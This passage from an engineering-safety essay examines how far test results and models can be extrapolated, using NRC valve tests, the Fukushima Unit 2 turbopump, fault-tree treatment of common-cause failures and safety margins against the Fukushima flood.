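Part of the error came from a friction factor that was too low, which a higher value would correct. The rest was harder to correct because four of the six valves tested in Germany suffered internal damage while closing, which could raise the thrust beyond anything the equation predicted. The same valves had worked normally in gentler flows, so an engineer who extrapolated from thrust measured in those flows would have had no warning. Closing a valve from a half-open position could also miss the problem,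 because in some tests the damage began before the valve was half closed.

Static tests can also overstate the thrust a motor delivers. Scarbrough reports that at the same torque setting a motor may deliver less thrust to the stem under flow than in an empty pipe, perhaps because stem friction rises with the load. This loss adds to the problem that the valve needs more thrust under flow than expected.

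The laboratory tests covered only six valves, of types that the NRC considered typical of a few particular systems, but valves in working plants had the same problem. In March 1988, a valve in the emergency feedwater system of the Catawba plant failed to close fully against high pressure and flow, and later tests found others at both of the plant's reactors that also could not close. In 1989, a valve at the Palisades plant failed in a similar way. When utilities began testing their own valves under pressure, Scarbrough writes, many needed more thrust than the manufacturers had predicted. Both valves in a pair often had this shortfall, because the same equation had been used to size their motors.

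### What Generic Letter 89-10 asked for

The NRC sent the letter in June 1989, between the first and second series of tests. The agency already expected valves to fail under design-basis conditions "much more often than had previously been estimated". The actions in the letter were formally recommendations, but utilities had to reply in writing. For each safety-related motor-operated valve, the utility was to work out the greatest pressure difference in the design basis, set the switches accordingly, and test the valve at that pressure or flow where practicable. Utilities were to complete the first round in five years or three refuelling outages, whichever was longer, and check the switch settings repeatedly afterwards.

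If such a test was impracticable, the owner had to document why and use an alternative. The preferred alternative was a design-basis test of a comparable valve, in a plant or a laboratory. Until such a result was available, the owner could extrapolate from the best data available. The NRC said it did not recommend simulating a pipe break at the plant, but owners who relied on a valve to stop the flow from a break had to include the break in their calculations.

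After the second test series, NRC (1990) prioritised the valves in the most exposed pipes of boiling-water reactors. It gave owners 120 days to identify deficient valves in those pipes and 18 months, or until the end of the next refuelling outage if that was later, to correct them. It judged that the plants could keep running in the meantime.

By 1994, the owners of these reactors had modified or adjusted many valves. Many utilities planned to return to static tests, with better instruments, for the periodic checks, but Scarbrough notes that none had yet shown that such tests could demonstrate performance under design-basis conditions. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC inspections completed in 2022 still found that owners had borrowed friction factors without justification and made assumptions about motors under load without enough test data. Many of these faults were minor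 because the valves had more thrust than they needed.

### The pump at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 2

In the second case, a pump did better than anyone had assumed. When a boiling-water reactor loses its normal cooling, a small turbine can use the reactor's own steam to pump water back into it. This is usually a Terry turbine, a type more than a century old, in which nozzles blow steam into buckets cut into a solid wheel. Patil, Wang and colleagues note in *Two-phase operation of a Terry steam turbine using air and water mixtures* that the turbine is inefficient but that nuclear plants value its reliability in abnormal conditions.

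The turbine needs no electric motor, but its controls run on batteries. They adjust its speed and normally stop the pump before the reactor overfills. Analysts expected that without the controls, the pump would run at full power until water rose into the steam pipe, entered the turbine and made it fail. Risk studies therefore counted on the pump only for as long as the batteries would last, typically 4 to 12 hours. *Terry Turbopump Expanded Operating Band Program Experimental and Modeling Efforts* (Osborn, 2017) summarises an NRC study from before the accident, which assumed that the batteries ran out after 4 hours and calculated that the core would melt at 10 hours.

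On 11 March 2011, the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi disabled Unit 2's batteries about an hour after the earthquake. The unit's Terry turbopump was already running and continued to run for nearly three days. *Terry Turbopump Expanded Operating Band Modeling and Simulation Efforts* (Gilkey, Solom and colleagues, 2021) gives 68 hours as the longest run, while *Performance evaluation of a Terry GS-2 steam impulse turbine with air-water mixtures* (Vandervort, Lukasik and colleagues, 2021) gives more than 70. The core was damaged only after the pump stopped.

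The flooding that analysts had expected to destroy the turbine probably regulated it. As the reactor overfilled, water entered the steam pipe and slowed the turbine. The pump then delivered less water, so the reactor's water level fell. Drier steam then reached the turbine, and the turbine sped up again. Engineers have inferred this cycle from models and from pressure and water-level records, but nobody observed it directly.

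Even the amount of water the pump delivered is uncertain. TEPCO, which owns the plant, concluded that the pump could not have been running as designed without control power. In its accident analysis, TEPCO assumed a flow of 30 cubic metres an hour, about 30 per cent of the rated flow. But the storage tank had lost about 1,000 tonnes in roughly the first 11.5 hours, or about 87 tonnes an hour, which is close to the rated flow. TEPCO had no information on whether the pump could sustain that rate with water in its steam supply.

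The pump operated outside its design range and did better than predicted, while the valves did worse than predicted under untested conditions inside theirs. In either case, a record of routine tests, however long, would not have shown even whether performance would be better or worse than predicted.

### The Sandia and Texas A&M tests

If operators can rely on the pump to run for days without batteries, they have much more time to bring in other equipment. The US Department of Energy, the American nuclear industry and Japanese partners therefore paid for a programme to find the pump's real limits. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, did the modelling, and Texas A&M University did most of the experiments.

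The original plan included full-size steam tests, one a long run at low pressure and another reproducing the events at Unit 2. Gilkey, Solom and Andrews were still refining the plans for steam tests in *Terry Turbopump Expanded Operating Band Modeling and Full Scale Test Development Efforts* (2019). Money ran short at about that time, and the consortium cancelled the tests. It replaced them with a combination of tests of a full-size turbine with air and water, tests of a small turbine with steam and water, records from plants where the pump had run for eight hours or more, and expert judgement about the effect of wet steam.

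The full-size turbine had a 24-inch wheel with five nozzles in use, and the small one had an 18-inch wheel with a single nozzle. The experimenters held each turbine at a chosen speed with an adjustable brake and measured its torque. Vandervort and colleagues ran the large turbine at up to 4,000 revolutions a minute, with inlet pressures of 20 to 70 psi and mixtures ranging from pure air to 95 per cent water by weight. Torque fell linearly as speed rose, as expected from the theory of such turbines. Power is torque multiplied by speed, so it first rises and then falls as speed increases. The turbine could therefore develop the same power at two different speeds, a result that Gilkey, Ross and colleagues (2020) thought notable in *Computational Modeling of Terry Turbine Airflow Testing*.

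The physical model therefore had the right shape, but Gilkey and colleagues had to multiply its calculated torque by 2.32 to match the small turbine and by 2.53 to match the large one. They took the second multiplier from a single air test at about 50 psi and 1,818 revolutions a minute. With that multiplier, the model matched the other tests at the same pressure fairly well, although it overestimated the power at some of the higher speeds. The similar multipliers suggested that results from a small turbine might apply to a large one.

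The multiplier of 2.53, fitted in low-pressure air, did not carry over to reactor steam. When Gilkey and colleagues used it in a model of a whole reactor in 2021, the turbine needed only about 10,000 pounds of steam an hour to pump 39 kilograms of water a second. That is little more than half the 18,000 or so appropriate for normal operation, which the model matched only with a multiplier of 1.0.

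Gilkey and colleagues also found that the modelled system could regulate itself in three ways, one stable, one unstable and one in between. Which one occurred depended on details such as the height of the nozzles relative to the water in the steam supply. Self-regulation is therefore physically plausible, but the model could not yet show that every plant's pump would settle into the stable form.

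To study the cycle itself, the Texas A&M team connected the full-size turbine to a pump that sent water back into the turbine's own air supply. By June 2021 they had collected the data but not finished analysing it, and Sandia wrote only that aspects of the predicted behaviour "may have been observed". Air and cold water are also an imperfect substitute for reactor conditions, because hot water from a reactor partly boils as its pressure drops in the nozzle. Sandia's preliminary calculations for the valve in front of the turbine used a steam pressure of 300 psi on the turbine side, more than four times the highest pressure in the full-size tests.

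Idaho National Laboratory's *Terry Turbine Expanded Operating Band* nevertheless states that the research demonstrated performance up to and beyond 4 to 12 hours "with a high level of confidence". That is fair as a claim about what the turbine can do, since Unit 2 had already proved it and one of the manufacturer-style qualification tests that Gilkey and colleagues cite had sent a large slug of water through a turbine without damaging it. But it is too strong as a claim about how often the pump would survive, because by the rule for clean test records, one success in one trial is compatible with a failure probability of up to 95 per cent. There are good physical reasons to think the true figure is much lower, but they rest on a model whose most important number changed by a factor of 2.5 between air and steam.

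### When extrapolation is justified

Both programmes used a physical model to predict performance beyond the available tests, and both models were reasonable. The valve equation contains the right forces for a disc that slides on an undamaged seat. It failed because nobody had measured the friction factor under the relevant load, and because damage inside the valve added a force that the equation omits. The turbine model correctly predicted how torque varied with speed for two wheel sizes, but not steam consumption.

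A model therefore justifies extrapolation only if the same physical mechanism operates in the new conditions and the model has predicted results that were not used to adjust it. Ideally, those results come from conditions that differ in the same respect as the intended use. For example, successful predictions at new speeds support predictions at other speeds, but give little support for predictions about steam if the tests used air. Gilkey and colleagues partly recognised this in 2020, when they proposed fitting the model to some of the experiments and checking it against the rest.

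Testing at the extremes is the more direct method. A motor that can deliver 16,000 pounds of thrust would have closed the 6-inch Velan valve in all seven of its blowdown tests, and the owner can know this without a correct theory of friction. But a test at the highest pressure does not show that the thrust equation is safe to use at lower pressures. For that valve, a friction factor of 0.5 was high enough at 1,300 psi but too low at 600 psi, so an engineer who checked the equation only at the highest pressure would have approved it and then underestimated the thrust needed at a lower one.

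The fluid mattered as well. The Velan valve needed 9,000 pounds in hot water at 600 psi and 14,000 at 1,000 psi. A straight line between the two gives about 10,900 pounds at 750 psi, but in cold water at that pressure the valve needed 13,000. Before engineers can test at the extremes, they have to know which quantities to test. At Macondo, nobody had thought of the pressure inside the drill pipe. Even a model that predicts values poorly can help engineers identify which quantities to vary and where a new mechanism might set in.

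When engineers have neither a tested model nor tests at the extremes, the defensible choice is to assume that the component fails in the untested conditions, as the risk studies did for the Terry turbine. Sandia's engineers criticise that assumption because it hides options from emergency planners, and what happened at Unit 2 supports their criticism. But while underrating a pump may lead planners to overlook a useful way to cool a reactor, overrating a valve may leave a broken steam pipe open.

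### Whether realistic tests are practicable

Critics of this standard can object that nobody can test a protective component in a real emergency. No plant owner will break a steam pipe to see whether a valve closes, and the NRC did not ask owners to. Such a test can also ruin the component. Most of the valves tested in Germany were damaged, so closing successfully would not have qualified a valve for service.

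This objection rules out testing every installed valve in a real pipe break, but a valve of the same type can be tested in a laboratory, as the NRC did. Eighteen blowdown tests at two sites, two in the first series and sixteen in the second, were enough to discredit an equation that the whole industry had used. It is still difficult to show that the installed valve resembles the tested one. The NRC told owners to compare size, manufacturer, internal clearances and surface materials, among other things, and its inspectors later found that some owners had not justified how they grouped their valves.

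Cost is often the real obstacle to testing. The NRC estimated that the programme under Generic Letter 89-10 cost about $6 million per plant, or $60,000 for each of roughly a hundred valves, which is a serious expense but modest for a power reactor. The full-size steam tests of the Terry turbine were also technically feasible, since the consortium had planned them in detail before the funding fell. An owner may reasonably decide that a test is not worth its price, but the uncertainty remains.

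The estimate of 1.1 per cent at the start of this section shows how to account for a test that nobody carries out. If the untested demands are rare enough, the owner can assume that the component fails in all of them and still meet the target. Otherwise, the owner must add a second means of protection that works in those conditions or claim less for the component.

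## How fault trees treat conditions that defeat several components

If components fail independently, as premise 4 states, a designer can multiply the failure probabilities of two valves. The valves in the previous section are evidence against this premise, because both valves in a pair often had too little thrust. Engineers normally draw a fault tree to find out whether they can multiply the probabilities in a particular plant.

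### A fault tree for two valves

The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the NRC, is the standard textbook on fault tree analysis. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls it the leading source on how to do the analysis.

For example, a steam pipe may have two isolation valves in series, an inboard valve inside the reactor's containment and an outboard valve outside it. If the pipe breaks beyond both valves, closing either one stops the steam. The *top event*, the accident at the top of the fault tree, is that steam keeps escaping after both valves have received the signal to close.

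Below each event the analyst draws a gate. Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the events below it happen. Under an OR gate, one of them is enough. The analyst continues downwards to causes that need no further breakdown, usually because failure data exist for them. These causes are the *basic events*. A small tree for the two valves looks like this:

- Steam keeps escaping (top event), if both of these happen (AND):
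  - The inboard valve stays open, if any of these happens (OR): its motor does not start, its disc jams, or the power supply is dead.
  - The outboard valve stays open, if any of these happens (OR): its motor does not start, its disc jams, or the power supply is dead.

A *cut set* is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is *minimal* if removing any one event from the group would prevent the accident. Write M for a motor failure, J for a jammed disc and E for the dead power supply, with 1 for the inboard and 2 for the outboard valve. The tree then reads

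top event = (M1 or J1 or E) and (M2 or J2 or E)

and the rules of logic reduce this to

top event = E or (M1 and M2) or (M1 and J2) or (J1 and M2) or (J1 and J2)

Four of the five minimal cut sets are pairs of events, and the fifth is the loss of power alone. Suppose each valve's motor fails on 6 demands in 10,000, its disc jams on 3, and the shared power supply is dead on 1. Each valve then fails on one demand in 1,000. The four pairs together have a probability of 0.0009², which is less than one in a million. Loss of power disables both valves on one demand in 10,000, so it accounts for almost all of the risk.

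A fault tree can therefore handle dependence between components, as long as the analyst has entered the shared cause. The calculation requires independence only between the basic events.

### An off-design demand as a shared cause

If each valve has its own power supply, E no longer appears as a shared event. Suppose each valve still fails on one demand in a thousand, a figure that comes from demands inside the design range. A tree built from the specification gives a joint failure probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million demands.

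Now suppose that 1 per cent of demands come with a flow stronger than the specification allows for, and that each valve fails half the time against such a flow. An analyst who learns of this might correct the failure rate of each valve and square the result:

average failure rate = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006

0.006 × 0.006 ≈ 0.000036

This is 36 times the original answer and still far too low. Squaring the average treats the two valves as if each met its own demand, so that one might face a gentle flow while the other faced a violent one. But both valves are in the same pipe and meet the same flow. The correct calculation squares the failure rate within each condition and averages afterwards:

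0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025

Both valves therefore fail on about one demand in 400, or 2,500 times as often as in the tree built from the specification.

An operator who sees that the inboard valve has failed should raise the estimated probability that the outboard valve will also fail from 0.6 per cent to about 42 per cent. This is because about 83 per cent of inboard valve failures occur in the strong flow.

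Better valves of the same kind would hardly change the result. Even if the valves never failed inside the design range, the joint failure rate would still be 0.0025, or one demand in 400. Adding a third valve would only halve it, to one in 800, although the rate calculated from the specification would be one in a billion.

Even the figure of 0.0025 may be too low, because it assumes that the valves fail independently once the strong flow is present. Each valve might instead fail in half of the strong flows because those flows are too strong for any valve of that type. Both valves would then fail with a probability of 0.005 per demand, twice the calculated figure. Testers could not distinguish the two cases by testing single valves unless they also recorded the flow, because each valve fails at the same rate in both.

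### Why variation between conditions matters

The same effect occurs even without a sharp boundary between design and off-design conditions. Eckhardt and Lee derived it for separately written computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985).

Let θ(x) be the share of all programs, among those that programmers might write for a given task, that fail on input x. A difficult input has a high θ. If a customer picks two programs at random and independently, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². The customer doesn't know in advance which input will occur, so the relevant figure is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

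P(both fail) = average of θ²

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging this gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the answer under independence. The second is the covariance of the two failures, the amount by which joint failures exceed that answer. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. For the two valves, θ is 0.001 in 99 per cent of demands and 0.5 in the rest, so

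variance = 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.5 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00247

This accounts for almost 99 per cent of all joint failures.

Components that rarely fail do not necessarily fail independently. In a hypothetical example from Eckhardt and Lee, a designer runs several programs and takes a majority vote, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs fail independently, five are enough to bring the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion. If a few inputs each cause up to 10 per cent of programs to fail, the designer needs seventeen.

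*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) reports that an engineer, Hughes, reached a similar result for hardware in 1987, apparently without knowing of Eckhardt and Lee's work. His model replaces their inputs with operating environments, which include physical conditions and maintenance policy. Suppose a type of emergency pump fails on 10 per cent of demands. If its chance of failure is 10 per cent in every environment, two pumps fail together on 1 per cent of demands. If it always fails in 10 per cent of environments and never in the others, two pumps fail together on 10 per cent of demands, so the second pump adds no protection.

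A pump may fail today and work tomorrow in the same environment, whereas a program in this model either always fails on an input or never does. For programs, θ therefore describes the uncertainty about which program the customer gets. The formula gives an average over many possible pairs of programs, so a particular customer may get two that never fail on the same input.

### Different designs

Designers can try to make luck unnecessary by using two different designs. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Design A fails on input x with probability θA(x) and design B with probability θB(x), so both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

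P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the conditions that are hard for one design tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose that the difficult demands for valve A are the 1 per cent with a strong flow, and those for valve B are a different 1 per cent, in which the fluid is full of grit. Each valve still fails on half of its difficult demands and on one in a thousand of the others. The average failure rate of each valve is still 0.006, but both now fail on only about 11 demands in a million, compared with 36 under independence and 2,500 for two valves of the same type.

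Reactor valves may provide a real example. The NRC reported that one plant used globe valves, which close with a plug instead of a sliding gate, and had mounted the inboard one so that steam flow helped push it shut. If this works as expected, a strong flow makes that valve more likely to close and a gate valve less likely to.

Using a different design does not help if the same condition is likely to make both designs fail. Steam filling a room, for example, can disable two electric motors from different manufacturers. Littlewood thinks the covariance between two designs' failure probabilities across conditions is unlikely to be negative in practice. He argues only that, other things being equal, two different designs should do better than two components of the same type.

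### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *N-version programming*, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the computer runs them all and takes a majority vote. Designers of critical software had often hoped that using separate teams would be enough to make the programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

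Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a task that came from an aerospace company. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

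Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.0007, and the worst program failed on slightly less than 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 127 inputs with multiple failures. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

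Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero degrees, but forgot 180 degrees. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

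The programs in the experiment were supposed to handle all the inputs, so nothing in it was strictly off-design. The independence assumption can therefore fail even when every demand is within the design range.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. They said that the programs were small, the students had followed no prescribed development method, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. They expected a more rigorous process to remove most of the faults, and said that a six-program study at UCLA had obtained different results. Knight and Leveson answered the critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

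Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also done their own testing and that the programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA studies that had reported failure rates. They could find no test of independence in the UCLA study, which had counted identical faults instead of simultaneous failures. The difference matters because some of their own programs had failed together through faults that looked unrelated. They also pointed to a later NASA study that one of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on. It used 20 programs from four universities and again rejected independence.

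The objection about scale is still reasonable, because short student programs are weak evidence of how strongly failures depend on each other in aircraft control software. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they studied. But anyone who multiplies the failure rates needs a measurement that supports independence, and the critics did not have one.

Voting still improved average reliability in the experiment. Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.00004 for systems of three programs, about one-seventeenth of the average for a single program. Their failure counts imply that the rate would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so a good average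 does not justify a strong claim about any particular system.

Separate teams can also make other errors more likely. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have had to restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch errors in the requirements. Airbus did use diverse software in its A320, but the aircraft's certification did not rely on that diversity.

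Cost used to be another obstacle to writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same program. Eckhardt and Lee's result should apply to these versions too, since it only requires that some inputs are harder than others.

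### Generic Issue 87

The NRC faced the two-valve problem in a real system. Many boiling-water reactors have a high-pressure coolant injection system, which uses steam from the reactor to drive a pump that returns water to it. The steam pipe has one isolation valve inside the containment and one outside, and in most plants both are normally open. In 1983 NRC staff asked for an assessment of what would happen if the pipe broke and neither valve closed.

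The NRC's *Issue 87* describes the calculation. The analysts used an earlier risk study to estimate that this pipe would break about 5 times in 100,000 reactor-years. They estimated a 0.08 chance that the plant would fail to keep the core covered with water using its normal feedwater pumps. They lacked the engineering data to say how often both valves would fail, because even the manufacturers could not test the valves closing against the flow from a break.

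The analysts reasoned that if conditions beyond its design capability defeated one valve, it was "most probable that the second valve would also fail to function". They therefore calculated two bounds instead of one estimate. For the upper bound, they assumed that both valves always fail in a pipe break:

0.00005 × 1 × 1 × 0.08 = 0.000004 core melts per reactor-year

For the lower bound, they assumed that the valves were adequate and failed independently, each on one demand in a thousand:

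0.00005 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.08 = 0.000000000004 core melts per reactor-year

The upper bound is one core melt in 250,000 reactor-years, and the lower bound is one in 250 billion. The entire difference, a factor of a million, comes from the assumption about the valves.

In the earlier example's terms, every demand in this calculation is difficult, because the valves only have to act after a pipe break. For a pair of similar valves, an untested condition inside the design range, like this one, is no less dangerous than one outside the specification.

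In some plants, the steam could also spread through an open door or ventilation opening into the emergency cooling pump rooms and expose the pumps to conditions beyond their design. For both bounds, the analysts assumed that an uncontrolled leak would disable the low-pressure cooling pumps. A single broken pipe could therefore take the isolation valves, the cooling pumps and the containment, which the leak bypasses, out of their design range.

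The NRC ranked the issue as high priority, partly because of a similar calculation for another pipe, and paid for the valve tests described in the previous section. Those tests showed that the upper bound was the more realistic one for many valves. The analysts had also considered keeping the outboard valve closed until the pump was needed, as two plants already did. Most of the time, the valve would then not have to close against a strong flow, though it would be no better at doing so.

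### Putting the shared condition into the calculation

Analysts have several ways to represent such dependence. Applied to the two identical valves of the worked example, they give these results:

| Method | Both valves fail | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|
| Tree built from the specification | 1 in 1,000,000 | Failure rate inside the design range |
| Beta-factor of 0.1, applied to that rate | 1 in 10,000 | The same rate, and a typical share of shared failures |
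| Beta-factor of 0.42, applied to the average rate | 1 in 400 | Average failure rate over real demands, and the actual share of shared failures |
| Separate tree for each condition | 1 in 400 | How often each condition occurs, and the failure rate in it |
| Explicit event that defeats both valves | 1 in 200 | How often the flow is too strong for this type of valve |

The *beta-factor* β is the simplest. It is the probability that, when one component has failed, a common cause has disabled the others too. For two components with failure rate p, it gives

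P(both fail) ≈ β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

Littlewood cites an older British study whose data gave values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. The study considered a system that works if two of its three components work and that is allowed to fail on fewer than one in a thousand demands. If the components fail independently, a failure rate of 0.018 for each is low enough. With a realistic allowance for common causes, the rate has to be below 0.005.

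A beta-factor is much better than nothing, but it only redistributes failures that p already includes. If p comes from tests inside the design range, even a β of 1 gives the two valves a joint failure rate of 0.001, less than half the true figure. In Issue 87, a β of 0.1 would have given an estimate of about four core melts in 10 billion reactor-years, 10,000 times lower than the upper bound.

Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant as components improve, though he found little hard evidence either way. In the two-valve example, β rises from 0.42 to 0.5 if the manufacturer eliminates every failure inside the design range, because only the shared failures are left. An analyst who kept the old value would conclude that the improvement reduced joint failures by about a sixth, when it hardly reduced them at all.

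Separate trees avoid this problem. The analyst draws one tree for normal flow, where both valves fail on one demand in a million, and another for strong flow, where both fail on one in four, then weights the results by how often each flow occurs. The weighted result is exact if the valves fail independently within each condition. By Eckhardt and Lee's theorem, that requires the failure rate to be roughly constant within the condition, so the analyst may need to split a category such as "strong flow" into moderate and violent flow. The number of trees grows quickly when pressure, temperature and fluid all vary.

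The analyst can also keep a single tree and add a basic event such as "flow exceeds what this type of valve can close against", entered under both valves as the power supply is. The event is then a minimal cut set by itself. A reader who sees it in the list can tell that two valves provide no more protection than one against that flow, even if nobody has a reliable figure for the event's probability. This method works only if the event always defeats both valves. If each valve has some chance of closing against the strong flow, the analyst has to add another event for each valve's failure in that condition, which brings the result back to one in 400.

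Separate trees and explicit events can both represent off-design demands correctly. The numbers are hard to find, especially how often valves fail in a condition where nobody has tested them. When the numbers are missing, it is more honest to follow the NRC in calculating both bounds and then testing the valves than to borrow a beta-factor from other equipment.

### Conditions that nobody listed

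None of these methods helps with a condition the analyst has not thought of. Before the Deepwater Horizon accident, a fault tree for the blowout preventer could have included dead batteries, faulty wiring and leaking seals. It would probably not have included the pressure inside the drill pipe, so adding a second blind shear ram of the same type would have looked like a large improvement.

The defence of fault trees is that analysts who don't use them also overlook conditions, and are less likely to notice which ones matter. According to the NRC, the group that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study concluded that the agency could and should use fault trees and event trees more widely. NASA's experience also supports this defence. NASA recounts that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged it from doing further quantitative analysis. It relied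 on qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986, then resumed using fault trees.

Issue 87 is better evidence because it shows that an incomplete analysis can be useful. The analysts didn't know how the valves would behave, but they calculated that a single assumption changed the result by a factor of a million. This gave the NRC a good reason to pay for tests.

The defence is convincing when analysts use a tree to compare designs or to decide what to test. It does not justify a very small absolute probability. The claim that two valves fail together only once in a million demands is true only if all the unlisted conditions combined defeat both valves less often than that. Supporting this from experience alone would take three million demands without a joint failure, by the rule for clean test records.

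Littlewood advises allowing only conservative assumptions for safety-critical systems when nobody can measure what redundancy has achieved. An analyst can follow this advice by adding an explicit allowance for unlisted shared conditions. If the evidence only supports an allowance of one demand in 10,000, the analyst cannot claim a joint failure rate below one in 10,000, however many valves of the same type are in the pipe.

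## Safety margins and sudden loss of function

A fault tree covers only the conditions that an analyst has listed. Margin analysis offers some protection against the others, because it measures how far conditions can change before a component stops protecting. A flood wall several metres higher than the expected waves will also hold back many waves that nobody predicted.

### From factor of safety to failure probability

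The *load* is whatever a component has to withstand, such as a force, a pressure or a water level. The *capacity* is the load at which it fails. Engineers compare the two in two ways:

factor of safety = capacity / load

margin = capacity − load

A hook that breaks at 150 kilograms and carries 100 has a factor of safety of 1.5 and a margin of 50 kilograms. Neither number accounts for uncertainty, although hooks of the same type break at different loads and people hang different weights on them.

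Suppose that capacity and load both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with averages of 150 and 100 and a standard deviation of 10 each. About two-thirds of the hooks then break at between 140 and 160 kilograms. If capacity and load vary independently, the margin is also normally distributed, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1

The hook breaks when the margin falls below zero. The average margin is 50 / 14.1 ≈ 3.5 standard deviations above zero, so the probability of failure is about 2 in 10,000.

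If the load varies more, with a standard deviation of 20, the factor of safety is still 1.5 because the averages have not changed. But the standard deviation of the margin rises to √(10² + 20²) ≈ 22.4. The average margin is then only 2.2 standard deviations above zero, and the probability of failure is about 1.3 per cent, roughly sixty times higher than before. To bring the probability back to 2 in 10,000, the owner would need hooks with an average capacity of about 179 kilograms, a factor of safety of 1.8.

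The American nuclear weapons laboratories developed *quantification of margins and uncertainties* in the late 1990s, when test bans meant they had to use computer models and partial tests to judge whether the weapons would still work. For each important measure of performance, engineers identify the threshold at which the system fails and estimate the margin M between expected performance and that threshold. The central step is to divide M by its uncertainty U. If M/U is below 1, the uncertainty is larger than the margin, so the system could fail. Experts have suggested minimum ratios between 2 and 10 for weapons.

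Analysts define U differently, so the ratio means little unless they state their definition. The two hooks have ratios of 3.5 and 2.2 if U is one standard deviation, but 1.8 and 1.1 if it is two.

### Cliff edges

The hook calculation gives the probability that the load exceeds the capacity, but not the consequences. Two hypothetical coastal power plants each stand behind a six-metre wall, and the highest expected wave is five metres with a standard deviation of half a metre, so both have an M/U of 2. Water that comes over the wall runs into a car park at the first plant, but at the second it floods a basement containing the emergency generators, the batteries and the switchgear that connects the generators to the equipment they supply. A wave slightly below the top of the wall harms neither plant, while a somewhat higher one leaves the second without power. The second plant has a cliff edge,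 even though its M/U is the same as the first plant's.

Cliff edges are hard to find by testing only safe conditions. An engineer who varies the wave height between three metres and just under six will conclude that it has no effect on the power supply, because the supply works normally until the water reaches the top of the barrier.

Calculating margins one component at a time can also hide the point at which several components fail together. The generators, batteries and switchgear in the basement each have a ratio of 2 against flooding, but a single wave can exceed all three margins. To find that point, the analyst has to raise the modelled water level above the top of the wall and record which equipment stops working at each level.

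### The flood at Fukushima Daiichi

TEPCO, the operator of Fukushima Daiichi, originally designed the plant for a tsunami 3.122 metres high, the level measured after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes in its report on the accident that the lack of tsunami records at the site and of evidence of earthquakes directly offshore supported this low figure. The seawalls could stop a tsunami of 5.5 metres, a factor of safety of almost 1.8 over the original estimate.

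A method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002 raised the tsunami estimate from 3.1 metres to between 5.4 and 6.1 metres. TEPCO says it took the necessary measures. According to the IAEA, TEPCO used newer seabed and tidal data in 2009 to calculate a height of 6.1 metres, then raised the motors of some cooling pumps but did nothing to protect the emergency generators from flooding. Between 2007 and 2009, TEPCO ran a trial calculation that assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast. The result was a wave that would run up to around 15 metres and flood the main buildings. TEPCO and other utilities asked the Society to review the models, and the review was still in progress in March 2011.

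An analyst who took 3.1 metres as the best estimate and 15 metres as a plausible upper limit would have calculated an M/U of 0.2 (a margin of 2.4 metres divided by an uncertainty of 11.9 metres), even though the wall had a factor of safety of 1.8. The main buildings stood on higher ground and had a larger margin, but in the trial calculation they flooded too.

On 11 March 2011, the seawalls held back the first wave, which reached 4 to 5 metres. About ten minutes later, a second wave of 14 to 15 metres came over them. It flooded the lower floors of the buildings behind the walls and wrecked the shoreline seawater pumps that cooled most of the emergency generators. The surviving power sources differed among the six reactor units. Pumps and large valves needed alternating current (AC) from the grid or the generators, while instruments and controls could run on batteries.

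| Unit | Before the earthquake | AC power after the flood | Battery power after the flood | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running | Lost | Lost | Core melted |
| 2 | Running | Lost | Lost | Core melted after the turbine pump stopped |
| 3 | Running | Lost | Kept at first | Core melted |
| 4 | Shut down | Lost | Lost | Water still covered the stored fuel |
| 5 | Shut down | Lost, then supplied from Unit 6 | Kept | Cold shutdown on 20 March |
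| 6 | Shut down | One generator kept running | Kept | Cold shutdown on 20 March |

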